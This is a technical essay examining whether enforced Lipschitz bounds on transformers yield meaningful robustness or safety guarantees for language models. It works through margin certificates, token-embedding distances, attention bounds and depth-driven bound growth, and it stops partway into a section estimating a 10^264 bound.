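# Whether enforced Lipschitz bounds can yield meaningful guarantees about language model behavior

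## What a Lipschitz bound is and what it is hoped to guarantee

A Lipschitz bound is a number that limits how much a function, such as a neural network, can amplify any change in its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces about ten years of work on image classifiers with known bounds, which come with a proof that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter the label the classifier gives it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, enforcing a bound throughout training.

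Proofs based on Lipschitz bounds suit images because a pixel can change by any small amount. Text changes only in discrete steps, and a language model also has many layers and produces its answer by repeated random sampling. So it is much less clear what a Lipschitz bound guarantees about a language model.

### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The model looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to its input vector, an arrangement called a residual connection.

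The model uses the last position's vector to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A decoding rule then picks a token, either by sampling from those probabilities or by taking the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The new token is added to the text, and the computation runs again.

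This chain is continuous from the embeddings to the probabilities, but its two ends are discrete. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier's final label is not a Lipschitz function of the input unless the label is always the same, because the label changes abruptly wherever the top two scores cross. The token chosen by greedy decoding changes abruptly in the same way. A Lipschitz bound on a language model therefore applies to its scores or probabilities, and any conclusion about the words it produces requires a further step.

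### Bounds, constants and norms

A function f has Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector. Take f(x) = 3x: inputs that differ by 0.1 give outputs that differ by 0.3, so L = 3 is a valid bound. So is 5, and so is 1,000. The smallest valid bound, here 3, is the Lipschitz constant. For a large network nobody knows the constant, since computing it exactly is intractable, and researchers settle for an upper bound that may exceed it by any factor.

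The inequality above is a global bound because it holds for all inputs, while a local bound holds only in a stated region. The function x² has slope at most 2 between 0 and 1, so 2 is a local bound there, but it has no global bound because its slope keeps growing. Standard self-attention also has no global bound when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Newhouse and colleagues had to change the attention step and limit the size of the vectors that enter it before they could compute a bound. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) instead studies the local constant, which bounds how fast the output can change near a given input.

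A Lipschitz bound depends on the choice of norm. The most familiar norm is Euclidean length. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 2. The RMS norm is Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries, so a vector of 256 ones has Euclidean length 16 and RMS norm 1. Newhouse and colleagues compute the RMS norm of the vector at each token position and take the largest.

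Bounds stated in RMS norm can't be used directly in Euclidean formulas. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a logit change with an RMS size of 0.01 has a Euclidean length of about 2.2, and in the worst case the whole change is in the two logits that decide the answer.

When layers are applied in sequence, their Lipschitz bounds multiply. If one layer can amplify a change at most 2 times and the next at most 3 times, together they can amplify it at most 6 times. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each have a combined bound of 1,024. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, their bounds add. The softmax at the end does not increase the bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 1/2, where earlier literature had given 1.

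### The margin certificate

Suppose the highest logit beats the second highest by a margin M, and someone shifts the input by a vector of Euclidean length d. The vector of logits then moves by at most L·d. The cheapest way to close the gap is to push the leader down and the runner-up up by equal amounts, and a move of length s in that direction closes the gap by √2·s. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

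d < M / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is called the certified radius, and the proof that it holds for a given model and input is called a certificate. Once L is known, computing the radius takes one ordinary run of the network. With a margin of 4, the radius is about 2.83 if L = 1 and about 0.0028 if L = 1,000.

A large margin can be misleading without a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues plot two classifiers around one small photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

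The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound L, so a small L is not enough by itself. Dividing an L-Lipschitz classifier's logits by L makes it 1-Lipschitz, as Newhouse and colleagues mention, but the margin shrinks by the same factor and the certified radius doesn't change. In a language model, that division would also flatten the next-token probabilities.

The idea goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues that made adversarial examples famous. They found that changes to an image too small to see could make a network misclassify it. To explain this, they computed a Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time. The eight bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000, leaving aside the normalization layers. They noted that small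 bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that such examples exist. They suggested penalizing the bounds during training.

Five years later, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) supplied the missing margin. It proved the formula above and built it into training. At each step, the procedure computes an upper bound L on the current network's Lipschitz constant and adds √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one. The loss is then low only if the correct logit exceeds the others by enough to certify radius c. The trainer chooses c, but if c is very large, the best solution is a function that gives the same output for every image.

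### Robustness, predictability, safety

People hope for rather different things from a bound of this kind, and it helps to keep them apart.

Robustness is the claim that small changes to the input do not alter the answer. For a fixed network with a known L, this follows from the theorem above, whether the answer is right or wrong. The remaining dispute is whether the radius is large enough to cover any change that matters. Newhouse and colleagues say only that such certificates "may be useful" where a deployment needs strong robustness, for instance in robot control or against adversarial inputs.

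Predictability means that behavior on tested inputs carries over to untested ones. Szegedy and colleagues showed that ordinary deep networks can misclassify near neighbors of examples they classify correctly, contrary to a common assumption. With a Lipschitz bound L, the scores at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L·d, so a tester who has seen the scores at one input can bound the scores at the other. This is useful only when L·d is small, so a tester would need a tested input close to every input of interest.

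Nobody in this literature has proved more than that for a language model, and the claims made are weaker. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026), a paper on how to choose tokens, assumes that small changes in context shift next-token probabilities only a little. Its evidence comes from small random perturbations of the embeddings of 100 prompts in mathematics, programming and science. A line fitted through the results has a slope of about 0.04, and the 95th-percentile ratio of output change to input change is about 1.5. This is reasonable evidence about typical perturbations but not about the worst case, because adversarial examples lie in small regions that random sampling rarely hits, as Szegedy and colleagues observed. *Modular Manifolds*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the word "predictable" to describe weight matrices whose singular values stay close together,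 not the text a model generates.

The most ambitious hope is that a Lipschitz bound could assure safety by ruling out some outputs. This requires first defining which outputs to exclude. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a labeling function, which could be another model or a human moderator, to mark each token sequence as harmless or harmful. The Lipschitz inequality contains no such label, so anyone using it to argue for safety must also show how the bound relates to harmfulness.

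Much of the writing on this subject is motivation. Newhouse and colleagues list "protocols for AI safety" among possible uses in half a sentence, citing work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras on debate between AI systems. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, presents constraining the Lipschitz constant as a "principled way" to enforce stability and robustness in safety-sensitive settings. Luo and colleagues go further and call Lipschitz continuity "a fundamental principle for building and analyzing trustworthy neural networks."

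*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) makes the boldest argument. It treats the generation of one token as a map from one internal state of the model to the next, and gives each state a safety score. It argues that if the map has a Lipschitz constant below 1, any drop in the score shrinks by that factor at every step (at 0.9, about 12 percent of it would be left after twenty tokens), which ensures safety "regardless of conversation length." It also claims that a breach is inevitable if the constant is 1 or more. This second claim does not follow, because an upper limit that grows allows the deviation to grow but doesn't force it to. The first claim depends on an unstated premise. A map with a constant below 1 does pull every state toward a single resting point, but that doesn't guarantee that the output is safe there.

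Other work applies the inequality to changes in a model's weights, with the text held fixed. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a modified version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, if its new weights lie inside a ball where a Lipschitz bound guarantees safety. "Safety" here means that perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts held-out text, stays below twice its value after fine-tuning. The bound of 0.168 is an estimate from 100 random probes, multiplied by a safety factor of five. A proof would need a bound that holds in every direction, and even then perplexity is a poor measure of harm.

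*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes closer to what people mean by safety by bounding how much the rate of unsafe answers can change when the weights change. The paper describes the result as "a statement about staying close to the starting model, not a safety certificate." The bound limits improvement and deterioration equally, and the paper does not estimate the bound's constant.

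### The objection that the bounds are vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it is true but excludes nothing that could otherwise happen. For example, a guarantee that a probability will change by no more than 50 is vacuous, since no probability can change by more than 1. Critics suspect that Lipschitz bounds for deep networks are mostly like this, and the multiplication rule gives them good reason. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) says that the standard upper bound grows exponentially with depth and may be far larger than the network's actual slopes. When Newhouse and colleagues enforced a bound of 10 on a transformer, it lost much of its accuracy, and when they matched an ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10^264.

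Part of the trouble is that the calculated bound can be much larger than the true constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this slack on a small image classifier trained in the usual way. Their upper bound was about 40 times their estimate of the global constant, while the global and local constants differed by a factor of only 1.13. They estimated the constants by searching for steep slopes, which can miss the steepest, so 40 may overstate the slack. Still, nearly all of the slack came from multiplying the layers' bounds together.

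Enforcing the bound does not necessarily remove that slack. For example, a network can compute the absolute value |x| by making two copies of x, one with its sign reversed, replacing negative values with zero (the ReLU function) and adding the results. The Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1, but each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm √2, so the layer-by-layer bound is their product, 2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that networks of this type cannot represent |x| with a layer-by-layer bound below 2, and the gap widens for functions with more bends. In these cases, training that pushes the product down works against fitting the data.

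There are ways around this obstacle. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if they sort their internal values instead of zeroing the negative ones, or if they have residual connections. They know of no such result for functions with many outputs, such as one that returns a vector of logits. Another option is to use local bounds, since the certificate needs L to hold only within the region it covers, but these are hard to compute for large networks. Brau and colleagues also know of no transformer, for images or text, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design on which most of these methods were developed.

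## What a bound says when the input is text

Even if a transformer's Lipschitz constant were known exactly, with none of the slack described above, a certificate would cover only inputs close to a given input, and a prompt may have no other prompt close to it. Whether the bound rules anything out depends on the distance between texts, which can be measured in several ways.

### Every function on a finite set of prompts is Lipschitz

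With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. This set is finite, and every function on a finite set has a Lipschitz bound, provided that no two different prompts have distance zero. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio, over all pairs of different prompts, of the distance between the outputs to the distance between the inputs. This argument doesn't depend on the network, so it applies equally to a lookup table filled with random outputs.

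A vacuous bound of this kind can still look meaningful. Some transformers squash every logit into a fixed range, say from −30 to 30, so two outputs can't differ by more than 60 in RMS norm. If two different prompts are always at least 0.5 apart, the model has a Lipschitz bound of 120 on text, whatever its weights are. This bound is vacuous because it only restates the limits on the logits.

A Lipschitz bound L means that the outputs for two prompts a distance d apart can differ by at most L·d. This rules something out only if L·d is smaller than R, the largest difference between any two outputs the model can produce. With L = 10 and R = 16, for instance, the bound rules out nothing for prompts more than 1.6 apart.

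An enforced bound is a stronger property than the one the lookup table has, because it also holds for all the vectors that lie between the embeddings of real tokens. But a user who types text never reaches those vectors. On the prompts themselves, even a small L leaves a lot of freedom. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, prove that if some positive distance separates the examples of two classes, then a 1-Lipschitz network exists that classifies all of them correctly. Any division of a finite set of prompts into two groups meets that condition. So for any list of prompts, however arbitrary, there is a network with L = 1 that answers yes to every prompt on the list and no to every other prompt of the same length. (Their networks are simple feed-forward ones, not transformers, and their norm is Euclidean.)

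They also showed something like this in practice by training a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with random labels until it reproduced 99.96 percent of them. A limit on L restricts how much the scores can differ between neighboring inputs, but this restriction is loose when the neighbors are far apart, so a network can satisfy it and still memorize random labels.

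### How far apart two texts are

The simplest measure of distance between two texts is the number of positions where their tokens differ. It works only for texts of equal length. Inserting a word at the start shifts every later token, so nearly every position counts as changed. Edit distance also allows insertions and deletions, so the inserted word counts once.

Neither measure tracks meaning, since the same edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence in one task and be harmless in another. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tested classifiers by applying small rewordings to two sets of sentences. Inserting one word into the medical query "pain when straightening knee" turns it into "no pain when straightening knee", so they left negation out of the medical set because it made the correct label unclear. They kept it for the other set, in which users ask whether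 they are talking to a machine, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still that question.

Paraphrases pose the opposite problem, because prompts with the same meaning can be many edits apart. Casadio and colleagues list "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" among the many ways to ask the same thing, yet turning one into the other takes five word edits. A truthful chatbot should also begin its answer to the first question with "yes" and to the second with "no." Even a perfect measure of meaning would therefore place the two prompts close together, although the correct next tokens are opposites.

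If distance is counted in edits, every language model has a Lipschitz bound of 1 per edit, because two different texts are at least one edit apart and the total variation distance between two next-token distributions is never more than 1. A bound of 0.2 per edit would restrict the model only on texts up to four edits apart. It would also prevent the model from going from 95 percent "yes" to 5 percent "yes" when a patient adds the word "no", a change that a competent model ought to make. A global bound in edits that is small enough to be useful therefore seems to require a model that handles negation badly. Certificates issued for one input at a time avoid this problem, and some text classifiers have them.

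Casadio and colleagues doubt that a precise definition of meaning is tractable, since similarity of meaning is partly subjective and depends on context. In practice, researchers use a second network to turn each sentence into one vector, then verify a small classifier on regions around such vectors. The guarantee is only as good as the second network. When the language model Vicuna was asked to rephrase a message that ended by asking whether the other party was human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops that question. If a verified region contained this sentence's vector, the proof would establish that the classifier gets the sentence wrong.

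Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they are meant to represent. Usually, only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to any sentence. In their experiments, smaller balls around a sentence's vector were easier to verify but contained fewer other sentences. Regions drawn around a sentence and its rewordings were easier to verify than balls and contained more other sentences, partly because their size was better and partly because their shape fit better.

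A Lipschitz bound on a language model usually starts at the embeddings of single tokens, where closeness is an unreliable guide to meaning. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) reports that the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) between the word embeddings of "fair" and "far" is 0.531, while between "fair" and "equal" it is 0.537. "Reasonable" was somewhat closer to "fair", at 0.577, but a bound that counts replacing "fair" with "equal" as a small change must also count replacing it with "far" as a small change.

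*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the space around token embeddings in eight pretrained language models, in order to design a different kind of text generator. For 4,096 random tokens from each model, it compared the direction of the token's embedding with that of every other token in the vocabulary. Depending on the model, between 94.8 and 99.9 percent of the pairs were nearly at right angles, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Each token's nearest neighbor was closer than that but still not close, with an average cosine ranging from 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and a related model to 0.49 in Moonlight-16B.

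If every embedding has RMS norm 1, a cosine of c corresponds to an RMS distance of √(2 − 2c). The largest possible distance is then 2, and the median token's nearest neighbor is between 1.02 and 1.26 away, depending on the model. For the most crowded 1 percent of tokens, the nearest neighbor is within 0.62 in Moonlight-16B and within 0.99 in Qwen3-8B. A sample of this size can miss a few near-duplicates. The conversion also ignores differences in embedding length, which these models did not cap, and a model trained under an enforced bound may well space its tokens differently. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots the raw distances for five model families, and the distribution for Mistral has a second hump that the others lack.

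Jia and colleagues also added random noise to the embeddings of one model. The noise had to be about 14 times as long as the embedding before the original token stopped being the closest token in direction in half of the trials. In thousands of dimensions, a random step almost never leads toward another token. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that perturb embeddings at random, such as the one in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, because they test the model on vectors that no text produces.

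### Swapping one token under a bound of 10

The worked example below uses the model that Newhouse and colleagues trained with a bound of 10. The arithmetic is based on their published settings, but they do not report the result.

"Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants" caps each token's embedding at RMS 1, so two embeddings can differ by at most 2. It measures the distance between two prompts at the position where they differ most, so any two prompts of equal length are within 2 of each other, however many tokens differ. If all embeddings had RMS 1 and were at right angles to one another, replacing one word in a long prompt would move the input by √2, or about 1.41, and so would replacing every word. Inserting "not" shifts every later token by one place, so it would count about the same as a complete rewrite.

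With L = 10, a move of √2 allows the logits to change by 14.1 in RMS norm. How much could they change without the bound? In this model no internal vector exceeds RMS 1, and the model multiplies its final scores by 8. Assuming that the output matrix obeys the same limit as the other matrices, the logits have RMS norm at most 8, and two sets of logits can never differ by more than 16. So the bound does exclude something when one token replaces another, namely changes between 14.1 and 16. (This ignores an overshoot of around 10 percent that Newhouse and colleagues observed in weights limited by this method.)

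Averaging over positions instead of taking the largest change would reduce the measured size of a single swap to 0.045 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. But a bound of 10 in the original norm guarantees only a bound of 10·√1,000, or about 316, in the averaged norm, so the limit on the output change is still 14.1.

What matters for the prediction is single logits, and for those the margin formula needs Euclidean length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an RMS change of r has a Euclidean length of about 224r, and 224 times √2 is about 316. The certified radius for a margin M is therefore

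d < M / (316 · L).

For a margin of 5, this comes to 0.0016 at L = 10. At L = 10^264, the bound of the model that matched ordinary accuracy, it is about 1.6 × 10^−266.

This formula is pessimistic, because the output matrix usually can't put the whole change into two logits. Each logit is the product of one row of that matrix and the model's last internal vector, so the gap between two logits depends on the difference between two rows. Anyone with the weights can compute the length of that difference. Suppose the rows have length 1 and are at right angles, which is plausible because the limit on the matrix keeps their average squared length at or below 1. Suppose also that the internal vector has 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2, and that the layers before the output contribute a factor of 1.25 to the bound of 10 and the multiplication by 8 contributes the rest. The 316 in the formula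 then falls to about 39, and the certified radius rises to 0.013.

| Change in the input (largest RMS norm over positions) | Size |
|---|---|
| Certified radius, margin 5, L = 10^264 | 1.6 × 10^−266 |
| Certified radius, margin 5, L = 10 | 0.0016 |
| The same, using the assumed row lengths | 0.013 |
| Nearest other token, for the most crowded 1 percent of tokens (from the cosines of Jia and colleagues) | within 0.62 to 1.00 |
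| Nearest other token, median | 1.02 to 1.26 |
| Swap of two tokens at right angles | 1.41 |
| Largest possible change | 2 |

Even the improved radius is almost 50 times too small to reach the nearest neighbor of a token in the most crowded 1 percent. If the spacing in this model is even roughly similar, the certified region around a typical prompt contains no text other than the prompt itself. The certificate then guarantees only what was already known, that the same prompt gets the same top token.

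A guarantee that covers replacing one token with a neighbor at distance 1, still with a margin of 5, would require L to be below 0.016 by the pessimistic formula, or below about 0.13 with the assumed row lengths. A model with L = 0.016 could still change its answer, since the gap between two logits could move by 10 across the full distance of 2, enough to turn a lead of 5 into a deficit of 5. But most swaps between unrelated tokens move the input by about 1.41, only about 40 percent further than a swap between neighbors. The model would have to keep its answer when a near-synonym replaces a word and change it when "not" does, even though the two swaps differ little in distance.

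The large vocabulary also makes small values of L look safer than they are. Suppose "yes" has logit 20, "no" has logit 10 and every other token has logit 0, so the probability of "yes" is above 99.9 percent. Lowering the logit of "yes" by 10 and raising that of "no" by 10 swaps their probabilities. The RMS size of this reversal is only 0.063, because the norm averages over 50,000 entries and only two of them changed. Under the worst-case reading, an L of 0.045 permits this reversal when a single token is replaced by one at right angles to it. For the same replacement, an L of 1 permits an RMS change 22 times as large.

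A better choice of norm would make this visible. Luo and colleagues give a definition that uses one norm for the input and another for the output, which they consider nonstandard but useful for certificates. For a language model, a natural output norm is the largest change in any single logit. In that norm, the same model's bound of 10 becomes 2,236 if we know nothing about the rows of the output matrix, or 277 if the rows have length 1 and the other assumptions above hold.

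### Why L alone means little

A Lipschitz bound is in effect measured in logits per unit of embedding distance, and both units are somewhat arbitrary. On the output side, dividing the logits by the bound L makes any classifier 1-Lipschitz without changing its certified radius. Béthune and colleagues point out that every ordinary network in their setting has a finite bound, so each can be rescaled this way without changing its accuracy.

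The transformer with the bound of 10^264 becomes 1-Lipschitz if its logits are divided by 10^264, and its greedy output stays the same, at least in exact arithmetic. Its probabilities would become almost perfectly uniform. But samplers usually divide the logits by an adjustable number, called the temperature, before the softmax, and a temperature of 10^−264 would restore the original probabilities.

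The input can be rescaled just as easily. If we multiply all embeddings by 10 and have the first layer divide by 10, L falls to a tenth of its value while all prompts move ten times as far apart. The cap at RMS 1 prevents Newhouse and colleagues from lowering L this way. They also chose not to scale down their logits, so their L refers to the same logits they use to calculate the model's loss. These choices make their bounds comparable with each other. If a developer reported only that a language model was 1-Lipschitz, we would learn nothing about how it responds to a changed prompt.

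Béthune and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same fact. The usual training loss rewards large scores, which a network with a fixed L can't produce. They show that multiplying the scores by a constant inside the loss is equivalent to allowing a larger L, and they attribute part of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to leaving that constant at its default of 1. With a well-chosen constant, a small 1-Lipschitz image classifier reached 88.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset with 10 classes.

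It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. Béthune and colleagues claim that constraining the Lipschitz constant loses nothing for classification, where only the top choice counts, but concede an "obvious lack of expressiveness" for regression, where the values themselves have to be right. A language model also has to get the values right, because sampling uses the whole distribution over next tokens. The model can recover a larger constant by scaling its final logits with a temperature, but the bound on the logits that reach the softmax then grows by the same factor.

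The quantities that do not change under rescaling are ratios. One is the certified radius divided by the distance to the nearest token. In the example above, this was about 0.01 for a token with neighbors at distance 1, using the more favorable row lengths. Another is L times the distance between two prompts, divided by the full range of the logits (14.1/16).

### Inputs that can change by a little

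These objections don't apply to a bound when the input can change by a small amount, and language models do receive such inputs. Many accept images, which an encoder turns into vectors placed among the token embeddings. Casadio and colleagues, who work only with written sentences, note that raw audio can also be treated as continuous.

A digital photograph is also discrete, since each color value has only 256 levels, so the finite-set argument applies to it too. But possible images are much more closely spaced than possible texts. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 color values, the smallest possible change is about 1/14,000 of the largest in Euclidean distance. For token embeddings in the norm used above, the change to the nearest neighbor is typically more than half of the largest. An image therefore has an enormous number of close neighbors that look the same to a person, and a certificate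 with a modest radius can cover many of them.

Newhouse and colleagues offer some evidence that a smaller bound makes a network harder to fool. They compared two small image classifiers, both about 45 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images under deliberate attack, the one with the smaller bound lost accuracy more gradually, and fooling it took larger changes. They measured this only against particular attacks, so it doesn't prove that the network would resist others. They also trained the two networks with different algorithms, so the bound may not explain the whole difference.

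Text models can also take continuous inputs. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that a developer tunes by gradient descent and places before the user's text. These vectors need not match any token. People also intervene on a model's internal activations, for instance by adding a vector that steers its tone. A bound on the layers after the intervention limits the effect of a small change, regardless of the distance between token embeddings.

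A Lipschitz bound can give a modest guarantee about rounding. Rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used to save memory, changes each entry of an embedding by at most 0.4 percent, so an embedding of RMS 1 changes by an RMS of no more than 0.004. This maximum exceeds the pessimistic radius of 0.0016 but is within the radius of 0.013. Under the assumptions above, a bound of 10 would therefore prove that rounding the embeddings can't alter a top token that leads by 5. Rounding in the weights and in later calculations would need a separate argument.

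For images and audio, the bound must start from the pixels or the sound wave, so the encoder's bound multiplies the bound for the rest of the model. Such a certificate protects only against an attacker who must keep the input looking or sounding the same, but someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot can usually send a different picture.

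## Why the bound grows so large with depth

Newhouse and colleagues use the same short calculation to get both bounds in the worked example above, 10 and 10^264. They limit the norms of the weight matrices to 1 in one model and 16 in the other. Most of the difference between the bounds comes from the attention steps, which become more sensitive as their inputs get larger.

### Attention has no global bound

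A linear layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, and the spectral norm of that matrix is the layer's Lipschitz constant. Attention has no such fixed matrix. At each position, it multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the position's query with every key, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. So the input determines both the values and the weights used to average them.

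*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound. A small example shows why. Suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and the prompt is 0, s, −s. All dot products at the first position are zero, so the three tokens get equal weight and the output there is 0 for any s. With s = 10, increasing the first token by 0.1 shifts most of the weight to the token s and raises the output to about 5.8, an amplification of 58. With s = 100, an increase of 0.01 has almost the same effect on the weights, but the output rises to about 57.5, an amplification of 5,750.

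Making the other tokens ten times larger made the slope about a hundred times steeper, and the slope can keep growing without limit as the tokens grow. Kim and colleagues show that, in general, the slope at a zero vector grows with the variance of the other tokens. They suggest that this could make training unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

One remedy is to change the attention formula. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with minus the squared distance between query and key, and use the same matrix to compute both. A token whose key is far from the query then gets almost no weight, so it can't move the output much. Their version has a Lipschitz bound that holds for inputs of any size. In Euclidean norm, this bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

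The other remedy is to limit the size of the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this limit as insignificant in practice, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs. That is true, but any function on finitely many inputs has a bound, as the previous section showed, so the question is how large the bound is.

Ordinary transformers already limit the inputs to attention, because a normalization layer rescales each vector to a standard length. But near zero, this rescaling can amplify small differences without limit. Rescaling numbers to length 1, for example, turns 0.001 into 1 and −0.001 into −1, which widens the gap between them by a factor of 1,000, and smaller numbers give larger amplifications. Adding a small constant ε to the denominator restores a bound, though a large one. Newhouse and colleagues calculated the bound for LipsFormer, a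 2023 transformer designed to be Lipschitz. With ε = 10^−6, the bound on each attention step contains a factor of 1,000, and the bound for the whole trained model came to about 10^129. They removed normalization from their own models.

### How the bound depends on length and on the attention pattern

If no token vector is longer than R, attention does have a bound, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* gives an explicit one. Language models use masked attention, in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions. For one attention head (a unit with its own three matrices), the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is then at most

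√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n),

where n is the number of tokens, V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the double bars stand for the spectral norm. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies this bound by about 32. Making the vectors ten times longer multiplies it by about 100 once R is large.

The square root of n comes from prompts in which many positions attend to the same token. If that token's vector moves by δ, all n outputs can move by about δ, so the combined change has a Euclidean length of about √n·δ. For attention without a mask, the paper also proves a lower bound of √(n − 1)/2, so a tighter proof could not remove the square root. This lower bound holds for all realistic prompt lengths at the vector sizes found in GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that encodes text.

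The norm determines whether the bound depends on prompt length, though. Newhouse and colleagues use a norm in which n outputs that each move by δ count as a change of δ, so prompt length doesn't appear in their bound.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* also gives a Euclidean bound that doesn't depend on n, but it contains the factor e^(2‖A‖R²). At the vector sizes found in BERT and GPT-2, this factor alone would exceed 10^86, so the bound that grows with √n is much better in practice.

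The same paper measured the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4) on this text, compared with √n on vectors constructed to be as bad as possible. The trained GPT-2 did not fit this pattern. Its constant sometimes grew faster than √n, probably because longer passages also had longer vectors, so R grew with n.

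None of these formulas uses the attention weights themselves. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a local bound that does. At an input X (the matrix of all token vectors), it is

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ m),

where P is the matrix of attention weights and m measures how easily the weights shift at the most sensitive position. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights at a position, its sensitivity is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is 0 when one token gets all the weight and 1/n when n tokens share it equally. A split of 90 to 10 between two tokens gives 0.18, and an even split gives 1/2, the maximum. So the weights shift most easily when two tokens are tied for attention.

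This formula can grow in proportion to n, which is faster than √n. In practice it was considerably tighter on ViT-L, an image model that cuts each picture into 196 patches. Yudin and colleagues tested only image models. Because m is a maximum over all positions, a near-tie at one position is enough to make it large, and I expect that to happen more often in long prompts.

### The calculation for a whole transformer

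Newhouse and colleagues bound a whole model using only the norms of its weight matrices. A matrix's norm here is the largest factor by which it can increase a vector's RMS norm. Their models differ from ordinary ones in a few ways that keep the bound finite. Attention divides its dot products by the dimension of the query vector, rather than by the square root of the dimension as is standard, and multiplies its output by 1/3. Each residual connection takes a weighted average of a step's input and output, with weights 1 − α and α, where α is 1 divided by the number of residual connections.

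The calculation goes through the network twice, once for the size of the internal vectors (the activations) and once for the Lipschitz bound:

1. **Activation limits.** Every embedding has RMS norm at most 1. A feed-forward step can multiply this by at most the product of its two weight norms, divided by 1.1289. (That number is the steepest slope of the GeLU function, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the model divides by it.) An attention step can multiply the norm by at most the product of the norms of its value and output matrices, because an average is never longer than the longest vector in it. The residual connection then averages the old limit and the new one.
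2. **Feed-forward steps.** The Lipschitz bound of the step, L_block, is again the product of the two weight norms divided by 1.1289.
3. **Attention steps.** The core of attention, from queries, keys and values to the averaged output, has the bound max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), where v, q and k are the values, queries and keys. Their norms come from the activation limits. Multiplying by the weight norms before and after the core gives L_block.
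4. **Residual connections.** Each one multiplies the running bound by (1 − α) + α · L_block.

The formula in the third step accounts for two ways a change in the input can affect the output. If the attention weights stay fixed, a change in the values passes through an average, which can't amplify it. But a change in a query alters the weights in proportion to the size of the keys, and the altered weights move the output in proportion to the size of the values. A change in a key has the same effect, except that the weights change in proportion to the size of the queries. Values, queries and keys all grow with the activations, so the bound on attention, unlike the bound on feed-forward steps, grows with the square of the activation limit.

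### Where 10^264 comes from

The model that matched ordinary accuracy has a weight-norm limit of 16 and 24 residual connections, 12 around attention steps and 12 around feed-forward steps. Newhouse and colleagues do not publish a breakdown of its bound, so the figures below are estimates from their formulas, assuming every weight norm is exactly 16.

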